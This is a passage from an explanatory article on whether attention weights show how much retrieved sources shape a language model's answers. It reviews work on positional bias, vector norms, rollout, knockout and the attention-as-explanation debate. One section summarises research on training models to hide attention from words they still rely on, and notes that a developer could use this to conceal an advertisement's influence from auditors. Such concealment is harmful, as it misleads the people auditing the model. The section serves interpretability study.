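Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, found even less benefit under realistic conditions. In an initial controlled test, they moved one relevant passage through five positions among harmless irrelevant ones. The accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B was 80.8 per cent with the passage first, 79.0 with it second and 82.7 with it last. Similarly, when no passage contained the answer, the model was more likely to answer anyway if the misleading passage was at either end (36 to 44 per cent)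 than in the middle (28 to 34 per cent).

They then tried several orders for the top five passages from real search systems. With the strongest search system, Qwen's accuracy was 71.0 per cent in random order and 71.7 per cent when the highest-ranked passages were in the positions the model favours. No ordering strategy differed significantly from random order for any of the four models. Cuconasu and colleagues attribute this to the search systems, which rank misleading passages highly along with relevant ones. Over 60 per cent of questions had at least one highly misleading passage in the top ten, so favoured positions helped misleading passages as well as relevant ones.

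This is reassuring for average accuracy but much less so for attention shares, because effects that cancel over hundreds of questions can still distort the shares for one answer. Moreover, Cuconasu and colleagues measured accuracy, which can stay the same while attention moves from one source to another.

*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* estimates each document's influence by generating with different subsets of the documents. With ten documents in ranked order, the earliest had the most influence, as expected, since they were usually the most relevant and the prompt described them as ranked. When the documents were shuffled, average influence evened out across positions in all three models, including Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the models in which Yi and colleagues found the attention basin. Models may therefore attend more to the first and last documents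 without relying on them more. But the documents averaged only 50 to 90 words, and the two studies used different prompts, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

### Correcting for position

The simplest correction is to leave out the sink. Restricting the sum to source tokens excludes the first token but keeps any sink inside a source. An analyst can look for tokens that receive a large weight whatever the question, often punctuation or separators, and drop them before summing. In the medical example, the forum thread (B) has a mass of 0.030. If 0.010 of that fell on a separator, dropping the separator would cut B's share from 30 to 22 per cent and raise the agency's from 50 to 56 per cent.

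Sinks are another reason to add masses across heads before rescaling without the sink. Suppose one head has 0.95 of its attention on the sink, 0.01 on A and 0.04 on B, and another has 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20. Rescaling each head first and then averaging gives B 52.5 per cent, because the nearly inactive head counts as much as the active one. Adding the masses first gives A 72 per cent.

A second method, used by Zhang and colleagues, runs the model again with a content-free question such as "N/A" and subtracts the attention that each source receives in that run. If the sources and their order stay the same, this removes effects of position, length and formatting that are common to both runs.

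Subtracting the attention measured without a real question may remove too much when the aim is to measure trust. A health agency's name could attract attention whatever the user asks. The subtraction would remove that attention because it appears in both runs, although it is the part most likely to reflect the agency's credibility. An alternative is to keep a real question and replace the documents, as Yi and colleagues do when they use placeholder documents to measure how much attention each position attracts. Subtracting this positional attention would preserve the effect of the agency's name, provided the placeholders matched the real sources in length.

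Forcing attention to be equal across positions is riskier. Michail, Schuhmacher and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval*, using models that turn a passage into a single vector for search. They kept the weight of the sink-like token unchanged and evened out the rest across stretches of text. For one model, search quality on a 100-point scale was originally 88.8 for questions about the beginning of a passage and 71.9 for questions about the end. The correction gave 86.6 and 75.5 at half strength, and 77.3 and 77.2 at full strength. Full strength lowered the score for the beginning by more than it raised the score for the end, so some of the uneven attention had evidently been useful.

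Averaging over document orders avoids having to estimate the position bias. *AttnComp* uses a version of this to label its training data, counting a document as relevant only if it is selected in all of several shuffled orders. For attention shares, the answer should stay the same when the sources move, because otherwise the weights will be for different texts. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* keeps the answer fixed by feeding the model its original output each time the documents change.

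With three sources, three rotations put each source in each position once. The attention masses below are invented, and the first row repeats those of the earlier example.

| Order in the prompt | A (agency) | B (forum) | C (advertisement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| B, C, A | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.015 |
| C, A, B | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.025 |
| Average mass | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
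| Share of the average | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The agency's lead over the forum disappears. The agency's share was 50 per cent when it came first, 32 per cent in the middle and 38 per cent when it came last, and that range is worth reporting alongside the average. Rotation keeps most neighbours together, so B follows A in two of the three orders. Using all six orders would balance this as well. With ten sources there are more than 3.6 million orders, so the analyst has to use a random sample.

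The assistant answered the ibuprofen question with the agency's page first in its prompt. If that position really increased the page's influence, the 50 per cent share reflects a real effect on the answer, whereas the 40 per cent share is an average over prompts, most of which the assistant never received. An explanation of that particular answer should therefore include the position effect. The averaged shares, which remove it, are better suited to judging whether the assistant favours health agencies.

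Even with a perfect correction for position, the agency's page could receive a large share of attention because it is four times as long as the forum thread and may repeat more of the question's words. Adjusting the weights also cannot show that the answer depended on the page, because every run in the table holds the answer fixed and keeps all three sources in the prompt.

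## Why a large weight can have a small effect

Correcting for position changes how much attention each source receives, but a source's contribution to a head's output depends on both its weights and its vectors. Suppose a head gives source A 0.8 of its attention and source B 0.2, and treat each source as a single token. If A's vector has a length of 0.1 and B's has a length of 2, A's contribution has a length of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and B's has a length of 0.2 × 2 = 0.40. A therefore receives 80 per cent of the attention but supplies only about 17 per cent of the combined length of the two contributions.

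### The length and direction of a contribution

The vector in this calculation is the value vector after one more step. Each head multiplies its weighted sum of value vectors by a learned output matrix, and doing this before the sum gives the same result as doing it after. The output for a reading token t is therefore

output(t) = Σᵢ w(t, i) f(xᵢ), where f(xᵢ) = (xᵢW_V + b_V) W_O

Here xᵢ is the vector for token i when it enters the layer, W_V and b_V turn it into a value vector, and W_O is the output matrix. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed measuring each token's contribution by the length (norm) of w(t, i) f(xᵢ). It compared this measure with plain weights in BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words, on 992 Wikipedia passages.

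The separator token that ends each paragraph received very large weights, much like an attention sink, but contributed little because its vectors were so short. The rank correlation between its weight and vector length was −0.69. For ordinary words it was only −0.06, so weight and length did not systematically offset each other. The lengths still varied, with a standard deviation of about 22 per cent of the mean in an average head. The factor of 20 in the example above is therefore extreme, although the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest in the head with the most variation.

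BERT also gave common words shorter vectors. The correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its vector was 0.75, while the correlation between rarity and attention weight was 0.06, or 0.28 without punctuation and special tokens. Looking only at the weights would therefore miss most of this difference. If the forum thread in the medical example consists mainly of everyday words and the agency's page is full of drug names, the page could contribute much more than the thread even if both receive the same attention mass.

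The length of a contribution still leaves out its direction. Suppose the agency's page (A) contributes (0.4, 0), the forum thread (B) contributes (−0.4, 0) and the advertisement (C) contributes (0, 0.1). A and B each account for 44 per cent of the total length, and C accounts for 11 per cent. But A and B cancel, so the head's output is (0, 0.1), which is C's contribution. Tokens within one source can cancel in the same way, so an analyst should add a source's vectors before measuring length.

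The output also has to affect the answer. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, by taking the dot product of its final vector with a vector u for that token. Apart from a final rescaling, token i adds w(t, i) f(xᵢ) · u directly to that score. If u for the word "check" is (1, 0), A raises the score of "check" by 0.4, B lowers it by 0.4, and C has no effect even though it accounts for the head's whole output. Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show that a source lowered the answer's score.

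### Different weights, same output

Very different weights can also produce the same output when the changes in contributions cancel out. Suppose a head's value vectors have only one component, which is 1 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C. Weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. B's weight is three times as large in the second case, but the rest of the model receives the same number.

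*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proved that different attention weights can generally produce the same head output when the input has more tokens than a value vector has components. If the weights must also be positive and sum to one, there must be at least two more tokens than components. Value vectors often have 64 or 128 components, and the three medical sources have 550 tokens. With 128 components, one reading token's weights could shift slightly in at least 421 independent directions without changing the head's output.

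The proof concerns what an analyst can infer from the output. The model did use one particular set of weights, which anyone with access can read, and its queries and keys might not have been able to produce the alternatives. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) raises a similar objection, that Brunner and colleagues considered only the averaging of value vectors, although the size of the keys also affects whether the weights are identifiable. The result still counts against reading a share as a contribution, since giving B 20 per cent or 60 per cent can have exactly the same effect.

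Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and call the remainder effective attention. In the example, both sets of weights reduce to about 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43. These figures sum to 0.86, and in other cases some values are negative, so effective attention doesn't divide attention among sources. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a different correction whose weights do sum to one.

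Brunner and colleagues tested BERT, whose value vectors have 64 components, on texts of up to 128 tokens. Effective attention was identical to ordinary attention for short texts and diverged from it as texts grew longer. The peak on the separator token disappeared in effective attention, which agrees with the measurements of vector length. Retrieved documents are usually much longer than 128 tokens, so the difference is likely to matter more for them.

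### Where attention goes and what it moves

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) divides each attention head into two parts. The query-key circuit, which combines the query and key matrices, determines how much attention each token receives. The output-value circuit, which combines the value and output matrices, determines how a token changes the output once it receives attention. Because the two circuits use different matrices, where a head's attention goes isn't enough to determine what the head does with the content.

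In a one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied, 10 of the 12 heads appeared to copy, which means that attention to a word made the model more likely to write it. In such a head, a large weight does indicate support for the word. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) analysed a head with the opposite effect in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Given the words "All's fair in love and", the model's earlier layers predict a second "love". The head then attends to the first "love" and lowers the logit of that word, which makes "war" more likely.

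McDougall and colleagues tested both circuits on idealised inputs that each represented one token. For 84.7 per cent of the tokens in the vocabulary, attention to the token placed it among the ten whose logits fell most. For 95.7 per cent, a strong prediction of the token gave it the head's highest attention score. In web text, when the head's attention was large, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.2 per cent of cases. When they removed everything the head did except suppress tokens the model was already predicting, 76.9 per cent of its effect on the predictions remained.

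Suppose the medical assistant's earlier layers favour repeating "without trouble" from the forum thread, and a head that suppresses copying gives that phrase 0.7 of its attention. The head uses this attention to make the phrase less likely, but the attention still raises the forum's share. A sum over heads counts that 0.7 the same as 0.7 from a copying head. McDougall and colleagues studied one head of a small model in depth, so their work doesn't indicate how much of a current model's attention is suppressive.

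### Heads with several functions

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) conclude in *HeadVis* that an attention head's behaviour on broad data rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. They built a tool for inspecting heads over a broad range of text and applied it to Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model from Anthropic, where they work. Their findings give reason to doubt that an analyst could label each head as copying or suppressing and count its weights accordingly, since that would require every head to have one fixed function.

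Earlier research had identified one head as measuring the width of a line of text. On general text, it also linked the pieces of long words and the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". Another head was known to select the right option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activated it most strongly was a multiple-choice question. It seemed to find content that the model had marked as relevant and copy it. Luger and colleagues think this is probably one general function, though they are not fully convinced.

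A third head attended to items that did not belong. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one of the five was foreign. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If a model has similar heads for documents, the source that contradicts all the others could receive the most attention, whether the model then uses or discounts it.

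These findings are a problem for methods that select heads on a benchmark, as Zhang and colleagues did when they chose retrieval heads to rank documents. A head that finds relevant passages in chat histories might do something else when a patient asks about ibuprofen. The selected heads also worked on a second benchmark, but both benchmarks tested retrieval.

A single function may also be spread over several heads, which researchers call attention superposition. In *Progress on Attention*, preliminary work from 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained a substitute that imitates a layer using many small features, each with its own pattern for moving information. When they restricted each feature to one head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. In a separate experiment on value vectors, analysing two layers together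 required about half as many active features as analysing each alone. They interpreted these results as evidence that features extend across both heads and layers.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) similarly reports that about 25 per cent of the learned attention units were spread over several heads. But in May 2026, Luger and colleagues still had no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model. The earlier evidence comes from substitutes trained to imitate attention, whose features may not match the units the original model uses.

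*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* provides clearer evidence from an artificial setting. It describes transformers trained on sequences with several independent hidden factors, where the correct computation is known in advance. The task constrained only the heads' combined contribution, so it didn't require a separate head for each factor. If the same is true of sources, the contribution of the agency's page exists only in the sum of several heads' vectors, and averaging those heads' attention weights won't recover it.

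### Routes around attention

Each layer adds its output to the vector it received instead of replacing it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. If x is a token's vector when it enters a layer, the layer computes

x′ = x + Σ_h output_h

x″ = x′ + FFN(x′)

The first line adds the outputs of all the heads. FFN is the feed-forward layer, which processes each token's vector separately and has no attention weights. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that the final logits are a sum of contributions from every head, every feed-forward layer and the original token, and attention shares describe at most the contributions from the heads.

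The original token can influence the next one directly. In an example from Elhage and colleagues, "Barack" makes "Obama" likely without any attention to other words. Feed-forward layers can contribute much more. Ferrando and colleagues describe an interpretation of these layers as a memory, in which each unit responds to a pattern in the incoming vector and adds a stored vector in proportion to the match. Training fixes the patterns and the stored vectors. If the question about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets matches a pattern whose stored vector favours "check with a doctor", the assistant can produce that advice from training alone.

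Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured how much of a token's new vector came from other tokens. Based on attention weights alone, the share was 97 per cent in an average layer of BERT. It fell to 19 per cent when they used vector lengths and included the residual stream and the rescaling that follows it. The same method gave 16 per cent for RoBERTa, a related model.

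These measurements leave out the feed-forward layers, and including them could lower the 19 per cent figure further. But most of the tokens BERT reads are already correct and only need to be preserved, and the model mixed more context into the blanks it filled in. A model writing the next word of an answer may therefore depend more on context than this figure suggests.

### Mixing across layers

The residual stream at one source's tokens can also carry content from another source. Suppose the forum thread follows the agency's page, and a head in an early layer copies the agency's warning into the vector for a word in the thread. When a later head attends to that word, it retrieves the agency's content, but the attention mass goes to the forum. The page comes first, so it cannot pick up content from the thread, and this kind of mixing therefore causes attention to earlier sources' content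 to be counted toward later sources.

Luger and colleagues traced such a case between words. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head gave 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambia-related content into the vector for "a", which nobody could have worked out from the word itself. When the team replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell to 0.08, which fits the later head's tendency to link items that don't belong together.

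Brunner and colleagues estimated how much BERT mixes information between tokens by measuring how sensitive each token's vector is to each input token. The original token's median share of that sensitivity was 30.6 per cent after the first layer, 14.4 after the sixth and 10.7 after the twelfth. This is compatible with modest mixing in each layer, because small changes accumulate. For example, a token that kept 81 per cent of its content in each of 12 layers would end with about 8 per cent.

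Even so, the original token was the largest single contributor to about 70 per cent of the vectors in the last two layers, and nearby tokens contributed more than distant ones. Much of the mixing may therefore stay within a single document. But the texts averaged only 58 tokens, so they can't show how much content moves between long documents.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a method called attention rollout for tracing attention back through the layers to the original tokens. For each layer l, the analyst averages the weights over heads and arranges them in a matrix W_l, with a row for each reading token and a column for each token it draws on. Half of the identity matrix I stands in for the residual stream:

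A_l = 0.5 W_l + 0.5 I

R = A_L A_{L−1} ⋯ A_1

L is the number of layers. Each entry of R adds up all the paths from a reading token back to an input token, multiplying the weights along each path. Take a model with two layers, one token from A, a later token from B, and an answer token t:

| Reading token | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on t |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, layer 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | – |
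| t, layer 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| t, layer 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The token from A comes first, so it attends only to itself. Averaging t's weights over the two layers gives A 0.10 and B 0.50, or shares of 17 and 83 per cent. Rollout gives A 0.05 directly in layer 2, another 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12 through B, and 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.03 through t's own earlier vector, for a total of 0.20. B receives 0.34, so A's share rises to 37 per cent, because rollout includes the content from A that B passed on.

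The equal split between attention and the residual stream is an assumption, and apparently a poor one. It implies that about 49 per cent of a BERT token's new vector comes from other tokens, but Kobayashi and colleagues measured 19 per cent in 2021. With a weight of 0.2 for attention and 0.8 for the residual stream, A's share in the example drops from 37 to 24 per cent.

Rollout also treats each weight as a proportion of the content that moves. It ignores the feed-forward layers and the lengths and directions of the vectors, so a head that suppresses content counts the same as one that copies it. In models that write text, it favours early tokens. Abnar and Zuidema warn about this and say that the weights need to be corrected first. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses the method only to describe how attention spreads, and doesn't claim that it tracks the model's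 actual vectors.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. In the last layer, ordinary attention weights had a rank correlation of 0.29 with that change, compared with 0.71 for rollout. Ordinary weights from the first layer, where no mixing has happened yet, reached 0.69.

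Rollout did much worse elsewhere. Abnar and Zuidema tested it on DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT trained to classify film reviews. They compared last-layer scores with the model's sensitivity to each word, and the correlation was 0.09 for ordinary weights and 0.13 for rollout. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a model that generates text and tested it on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. Rollout's mean average precision, a measure of how well it ranked the relevant words, was 23.1 out of 100, compared with 73.7 for a method that perturbs the model's attention and observes the effect. The perturbation method is the paper's own, but the gap is large.

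The blog post *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow* describes a toy model whose attention weights can fail to reveal even a simple dependence. The model reads an address and returns the bit stored there. Flipping that bit changed the output about 99.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.5 per cent for any other bit. With a small memory, the lookup was visible in the attention weights. With a larger one, the final token's attention barely concentrated on the correct bit for most addresses. The post traces the information's route by flipping the bit, restoring the original vector at one layer and position at a time, and checking when the original answer returns.

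## Experiments that alter the attention weights

The vectors behind the weights explain how attention can misstate a source's contribution, but not how often it does. One way to find out is to change the weights in a trained model, keep everything else fixed and see whether the output changes. The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2019 and used small text classifiers. Most had a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and carries information forward, followed by a single attention layer that averages the resulting word vectors. Each prediction had one set of weights, so researchers didn't have to choose among heads and layers.

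### Shuffled and substituted weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained classifiers of this type to judge film reviews, sort news articles and identify diabetes in hospital discharge summaries, among other tasks. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

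They used Kendall's τ, the measure of agreement that Rikters and Fishel used for translations, to compare attention with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient is how strongly the output responds to a very small change in the word's input, and the leave-one-out effect is how much the output changes when the word is deleted. The average correlation between attention and gradients ranged from −0.02 on a reasoning task to 0.49 on tweets about drug side effects. On IMDb film reviews it was about 0.44, so the two rankings agreed on the order of roughly 72 per cent of word pairs. The average correlation with leave-one-out effects had a similar range, from −0.01 to 0.47.

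When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simpler stage that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients rose to between 0.50 and 0.79. These simpler classifiers are close to a single weighted average, in which a weight does measure influence. Much of the disagreement between attention weights and gradients therefore seems to arise because the recurrent network mixes information from different words before attention is applied.

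A weak correlation doesn't show which measure is wrong, and Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients or leave-one-out effects as the truth. *Order in the Court* (2021) compared explanation methods, including attention-based ones, and found that they tend to disagree. In the recurrent classifiers, though, gradients and leave-one-out effects agreed with each other more than either did with attention, by 0.20 to 0.25 on average.

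For the second test, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's weights 100 times without changing the word vectors. Many predictions barely moved, even where one word had held most of the weight. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the predicted probabilities by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. The search often found weights that differed by nearly the maximum possible amount. In one hostile film review, the original weights were concentrated on the word "waste" and the substitutes on "was", but the model's output stayed at 0.01, which is strongly negative.

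Positive diabetes cases were an exception. Shuffling their weights changed the predictions a lot, and the search found only substitute weights that resembled the originals. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in those summaries were precise indicators of the disease. By analogy, an attention share may be more informative when only one source contains the answer than when several support it.

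### Erasing the largest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set a more modest standard, asking only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors that enter the attention layer, regardless of any earlier mixing. Their method sets chosen weights to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. If the medical assistant had a single layer with weights of 0.60 for the agency's page (A), 0.30 for the forum thread (B) and 0.10 for the advertisement (C), setting A's weight to zero would leave 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C. Without the rescaling, the combined vector would shrink in a way the classifier never encountered in training.

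"Is Attention Interpretable?" (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tested models that sorted questions by topic or predicted a review's rating, with five or ten possible labels. Erasing the largest attention weight usually changed the output more than erasing a random one, and where it didn't, the two weights tended to be close. But the difference in effect was often tiny, even when the weights differed by 0.4. In models that attend to whole sentences, neither erasure changed the decision in 84 to 90 per cent of texts, even though most texts had ten or fewer sentences.

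Serrano and Smith think repeated evidence is part of the reason. Several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic. Similarly, the agency's page could receive most of the attention and still be dispensable if a second agency gave the same advice.

Serrano and Smith erased attention weights one after another until the model's decision changed, and compared several orders. Erasing the largest weights first took fewer erasures than a random order, but often more than following the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In all 16 models that mixed context before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models without such mixing, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better. They conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

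### What counts as an alternative

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but objected to the substituted weights. Jain and Wallace chose these weights separately for each text. A model computes its weights with parameters trained jointly with the rest of the model, so perhaps no trained model would produce the substitutes. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

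They first set every weight to the same value to check whether the tasks needed attention at all. On two news tasks, this lowered F1 (a score that combines missed cases and false alarms) by less than 0.01. Shuffling the weights can't reveal much about a model that doesn't depend on them. One of the two tasks, separating hockey posts from baseball posts, had also produced some of Jain and Wallace's lowest correlations (0.07 and 0.21).

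Next they trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much this alone changed the attention weights. The weights varied little on short film reviews, but varied so much on negative diabetes cases that Jain and Wallace's substitute attention weights looked less remarkable.

They then trained complete models to imitate the original's predictions with different attention. For each text, training minimised

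L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where ŷ stands for predictions, α for attention weights, a for the new model (the adversary) and b for the original. TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities. KL measures how far apart the two sets of weights are, and λ determines how much that distance counts. One set of parameters had to work for every text, which is a much harder condition than Jain and Wallace's. Even so, on all four remaining datasets Wiegreffe and Pinter found adversaries that matched the original's F1 with clearly different weights. They conclude that attention is easy to manipulate, but that the earlier search exaggerated how easy.

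The last test used the weights in a simpler model that processes each word without its neighbours. If the weights mark useful words, they should help this model too. The table gives F1 scores.

| Weights used | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, its own weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Original design, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
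| Simpler model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simpler model, weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simpler model, original model's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simpler model, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler model performed better with the original weights than with weights it learned itself, so the original weights are not arbitrary. The adversary's weights worked poorly in the simpler model on every task except anaemia, where they were closer to the originals.

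On IMDb, the adversary classified reviews as well as the original model (0.905), but the simpler model scored only 0.700 with the adversary's weights. Ordinary training had evidently produced weights that point to useful words, although a model of the same design could do just as well without such weights. The test therefore supports attention as a guide to relevance, but it doesn't show that the original model relied on the words with the largest weights.

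### Models that hide their attention

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to place little attention on words they still used. They chose a set of "impermissible" words for each task and added a penalty to the training objective:

R = −λ log(1 − m)

Here m is the total attention on those words. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69λ when m is 0.5 and 0.01λ when m is 0.01.

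In one task, the models decided whether a short biography described a surgeon or another physician. Pruthi and colleagues removed most female surgeons and male physicians from the data, so gender became a useful clue, and made words such as "she" and "Mr" impermissible. In a second, the models predicted the person's gender, defined by the pronouns in the text. In a third, each film review came with an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, and the whole review was impermissible. The table compares a recurrent model with BERT at λ = 0.1. For BERT, the attention figure comes from the head that attended most to the impermissible words.

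| Model and task | Accuracy without the words | Normal training: accuracy / attention on the words | With the penalty: accuracy / attention on the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, occupation | 93.3% | 96.4% / 50.3% | 96.4% / 0.08% |
| BERT, occupation | 95.0% | 97.2% / 99.7% | 97.1% / under 0.001% |
| Recurrent, gender | 63.3% | 100% / 96.8% | 100% / under 0.000001% |
| BERT, gender | 72.8% | 100% / 99.7% | 99.9% / under 0.001% |
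| Recurrent, film review | 49.1% | 76.9% / 77.7% | 60.6% / 0.04% |
| BERT, film review | 50.4% | 90.8% / 96.2% | 90.7% / under 0.01% |

The gender task gives the clearest result, because no model came near 100 per cent without the pronouns. On film reviews, the recurrent model lost accuracy but BERT did not, perhaps because the recurrent model was too small to satisfy both demands. Hiding attention was also possible in English-to-German translation, with some loss of quality. Attention on the matching source words fell from 20.6 to 7.0 per cent while BLEU fell from 24.4 to 23.7, and a stronger penalty reduced attention to 1.1 per cent and BLEU to 20.6.

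The models got around the penalty in at least two ways. Recurrent models moved the information into neighbouring words before the attention layer. When Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining attention on pronouns to zero, the recurrent model still identified gender correctly in over 99 per cent of biographies. A model with no recurrent network had learned much longer vectors for the pronouns, which offset their tiny weights. Its accuracy fell to about 50 per cent in the same test.

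Pruthi and colleagues then showed three graduate students biographies with words highlighted according to attention. With normal attention, the students thought gender had influenced 66 per cent of the predictions. With the hidden version, they thought it had influenced none, although both models used gender and were about equally accurate. The students also rated how well the highlighted words captured the factors behind the predictions, giving the normal version 3.00 out of 4 and the hidden version 2.67. Weights from an adversary of Wiegreffe and Pinter's kind scored only 1.00, because they usually fell on a single uninformative word. Three students are too few to estimate how often people would be misled, but their answers agreed almost perfectly.

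A developer with a commercial interest could use the same method to keep the ibuprofen advertisement's share of attention near zero while the advertisement still influenced the answers. The method requires deliberate training, so the experiment doesn't suggest that ordinary models' attention weights are misleading in this way. But when a developer has a reason to hide a source's influence, a small attention share isn't enough to rule that influence out.

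### Faithful and plausible explanations

Part of the dispute is about what an explanation has to do. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, which may be worse than an explanation nobody believes.

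Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that some definitions of explanation require only a plausible account. Under those definitions, substitute weights don't count against attention, because one decision can have several convincing explanations, and researchers have to ask people which ones convince them. When Pruthi and colleagues asked people, participants found their hidden attention nearly as convincing as normal attention, even though it was seriously misleading, so an auditor can't rely much on plausibility.

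If explanations have to be faithful, more of the criticism holds. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves think their adversaries should make anyone who treats attention as the one true account of a prediction more cautious. But even trained adversaries are not conclusive. Jacovi and Goldberg note that using them as evidence means assuming that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way. An adversary has different parameters, so its attention weights could correctly describe a different computation. This objection does not apply to the hidden-attention models, which placed almost no attention on words they needed to make their predictions, so their weights misrepresented their own computation.

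Serrano and Smith's finding also holds, since they erased weights within one trained model and compared the effects. But erasure assumes that parts of the input contribute independently, a weakness Jacovi and Goldberg describe. When two sentences repeat the same evidence, erasing either one alone has no effect, although the model may have used both.

The title "Attention is not Explanation" is too strong as a general claim. Learned weights did better than a random order in Serrano and Smith's tests and helped Wiegreffe and Pinter's simpler model. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail in some cases, because an explanation simplifies what the model did. They propose asking how faithful a method is for particular tasks and inputs, which seems the right question for attention shares. A share used to measure reliance has to be faithful, however convincing users find it, and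 the diabetes results suggest that its faithfulness will vary from one question to the next.

### Blocking attention in large language models

Current language models have many layers and heads, so changing one set of weights no longer shows much. Researchers instead block attention between chosen tokens, a technique called attention knockout, which *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) credits to Geva and colleagues (2023). For example, they replace the scores between the answer's tokens and source A with a very large negative number before softmax. The weights on A become zero, and the remaining weights grow to sum to one. This is Serrano and Smith's erasure applied to specific connections in chosen heads and layers.

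If a head has 0.95 of its attention on a sink, blocking the sink multiplies every other weight by 20, and a nearly inactive head then contributes a great deal. This disturbance may change the output even if the sink contained nothing useful. *How Language Models Process Negation* uses a variant that blocks attention to every token except the first and the current one, which keeps the model closer to its normal operation. *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution* (2025) makes each token in a layer attend only to itself, because setting the layer's attention output to zero can make the model produce gibberish.

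A knockout also needs a comparison, because if blocking any connection would damage the output, the damage is weak evidence that a particular connection matters. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), which studies how models choose among labelled options, blocks several kinds of connection in the same layers, such as those from an option's marker to its own description and to the other options. *VLA-Trace* (2026) blocks a route in every layer to test whether a robot-control model needs it at all, and in single layers to find where it is needed.

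Knockouts can also test attention shares directly. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) ranks heads by how much they attend to a stretch of text, without regard to the effect of blocking them, and blocks the text only in the top 1 or 5 per cent. An analyst could do the same for source A and compare the result with that of blocking it in the same number of random heads, much as Serrano and Smith compared the largest weight with a random one.

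Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased attention instead of blocking it, by adding a constant to the scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. They did this in every head of GPT-2, OPT-1.3B, and the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models. At the strongest setting, attention to these tokens when they were five positions back rose by 16 to 24 per cent. Predictions didn't improve in GPT-2 or the smaller Llama model, and seemed to get worse in the larger one. In OPT, gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

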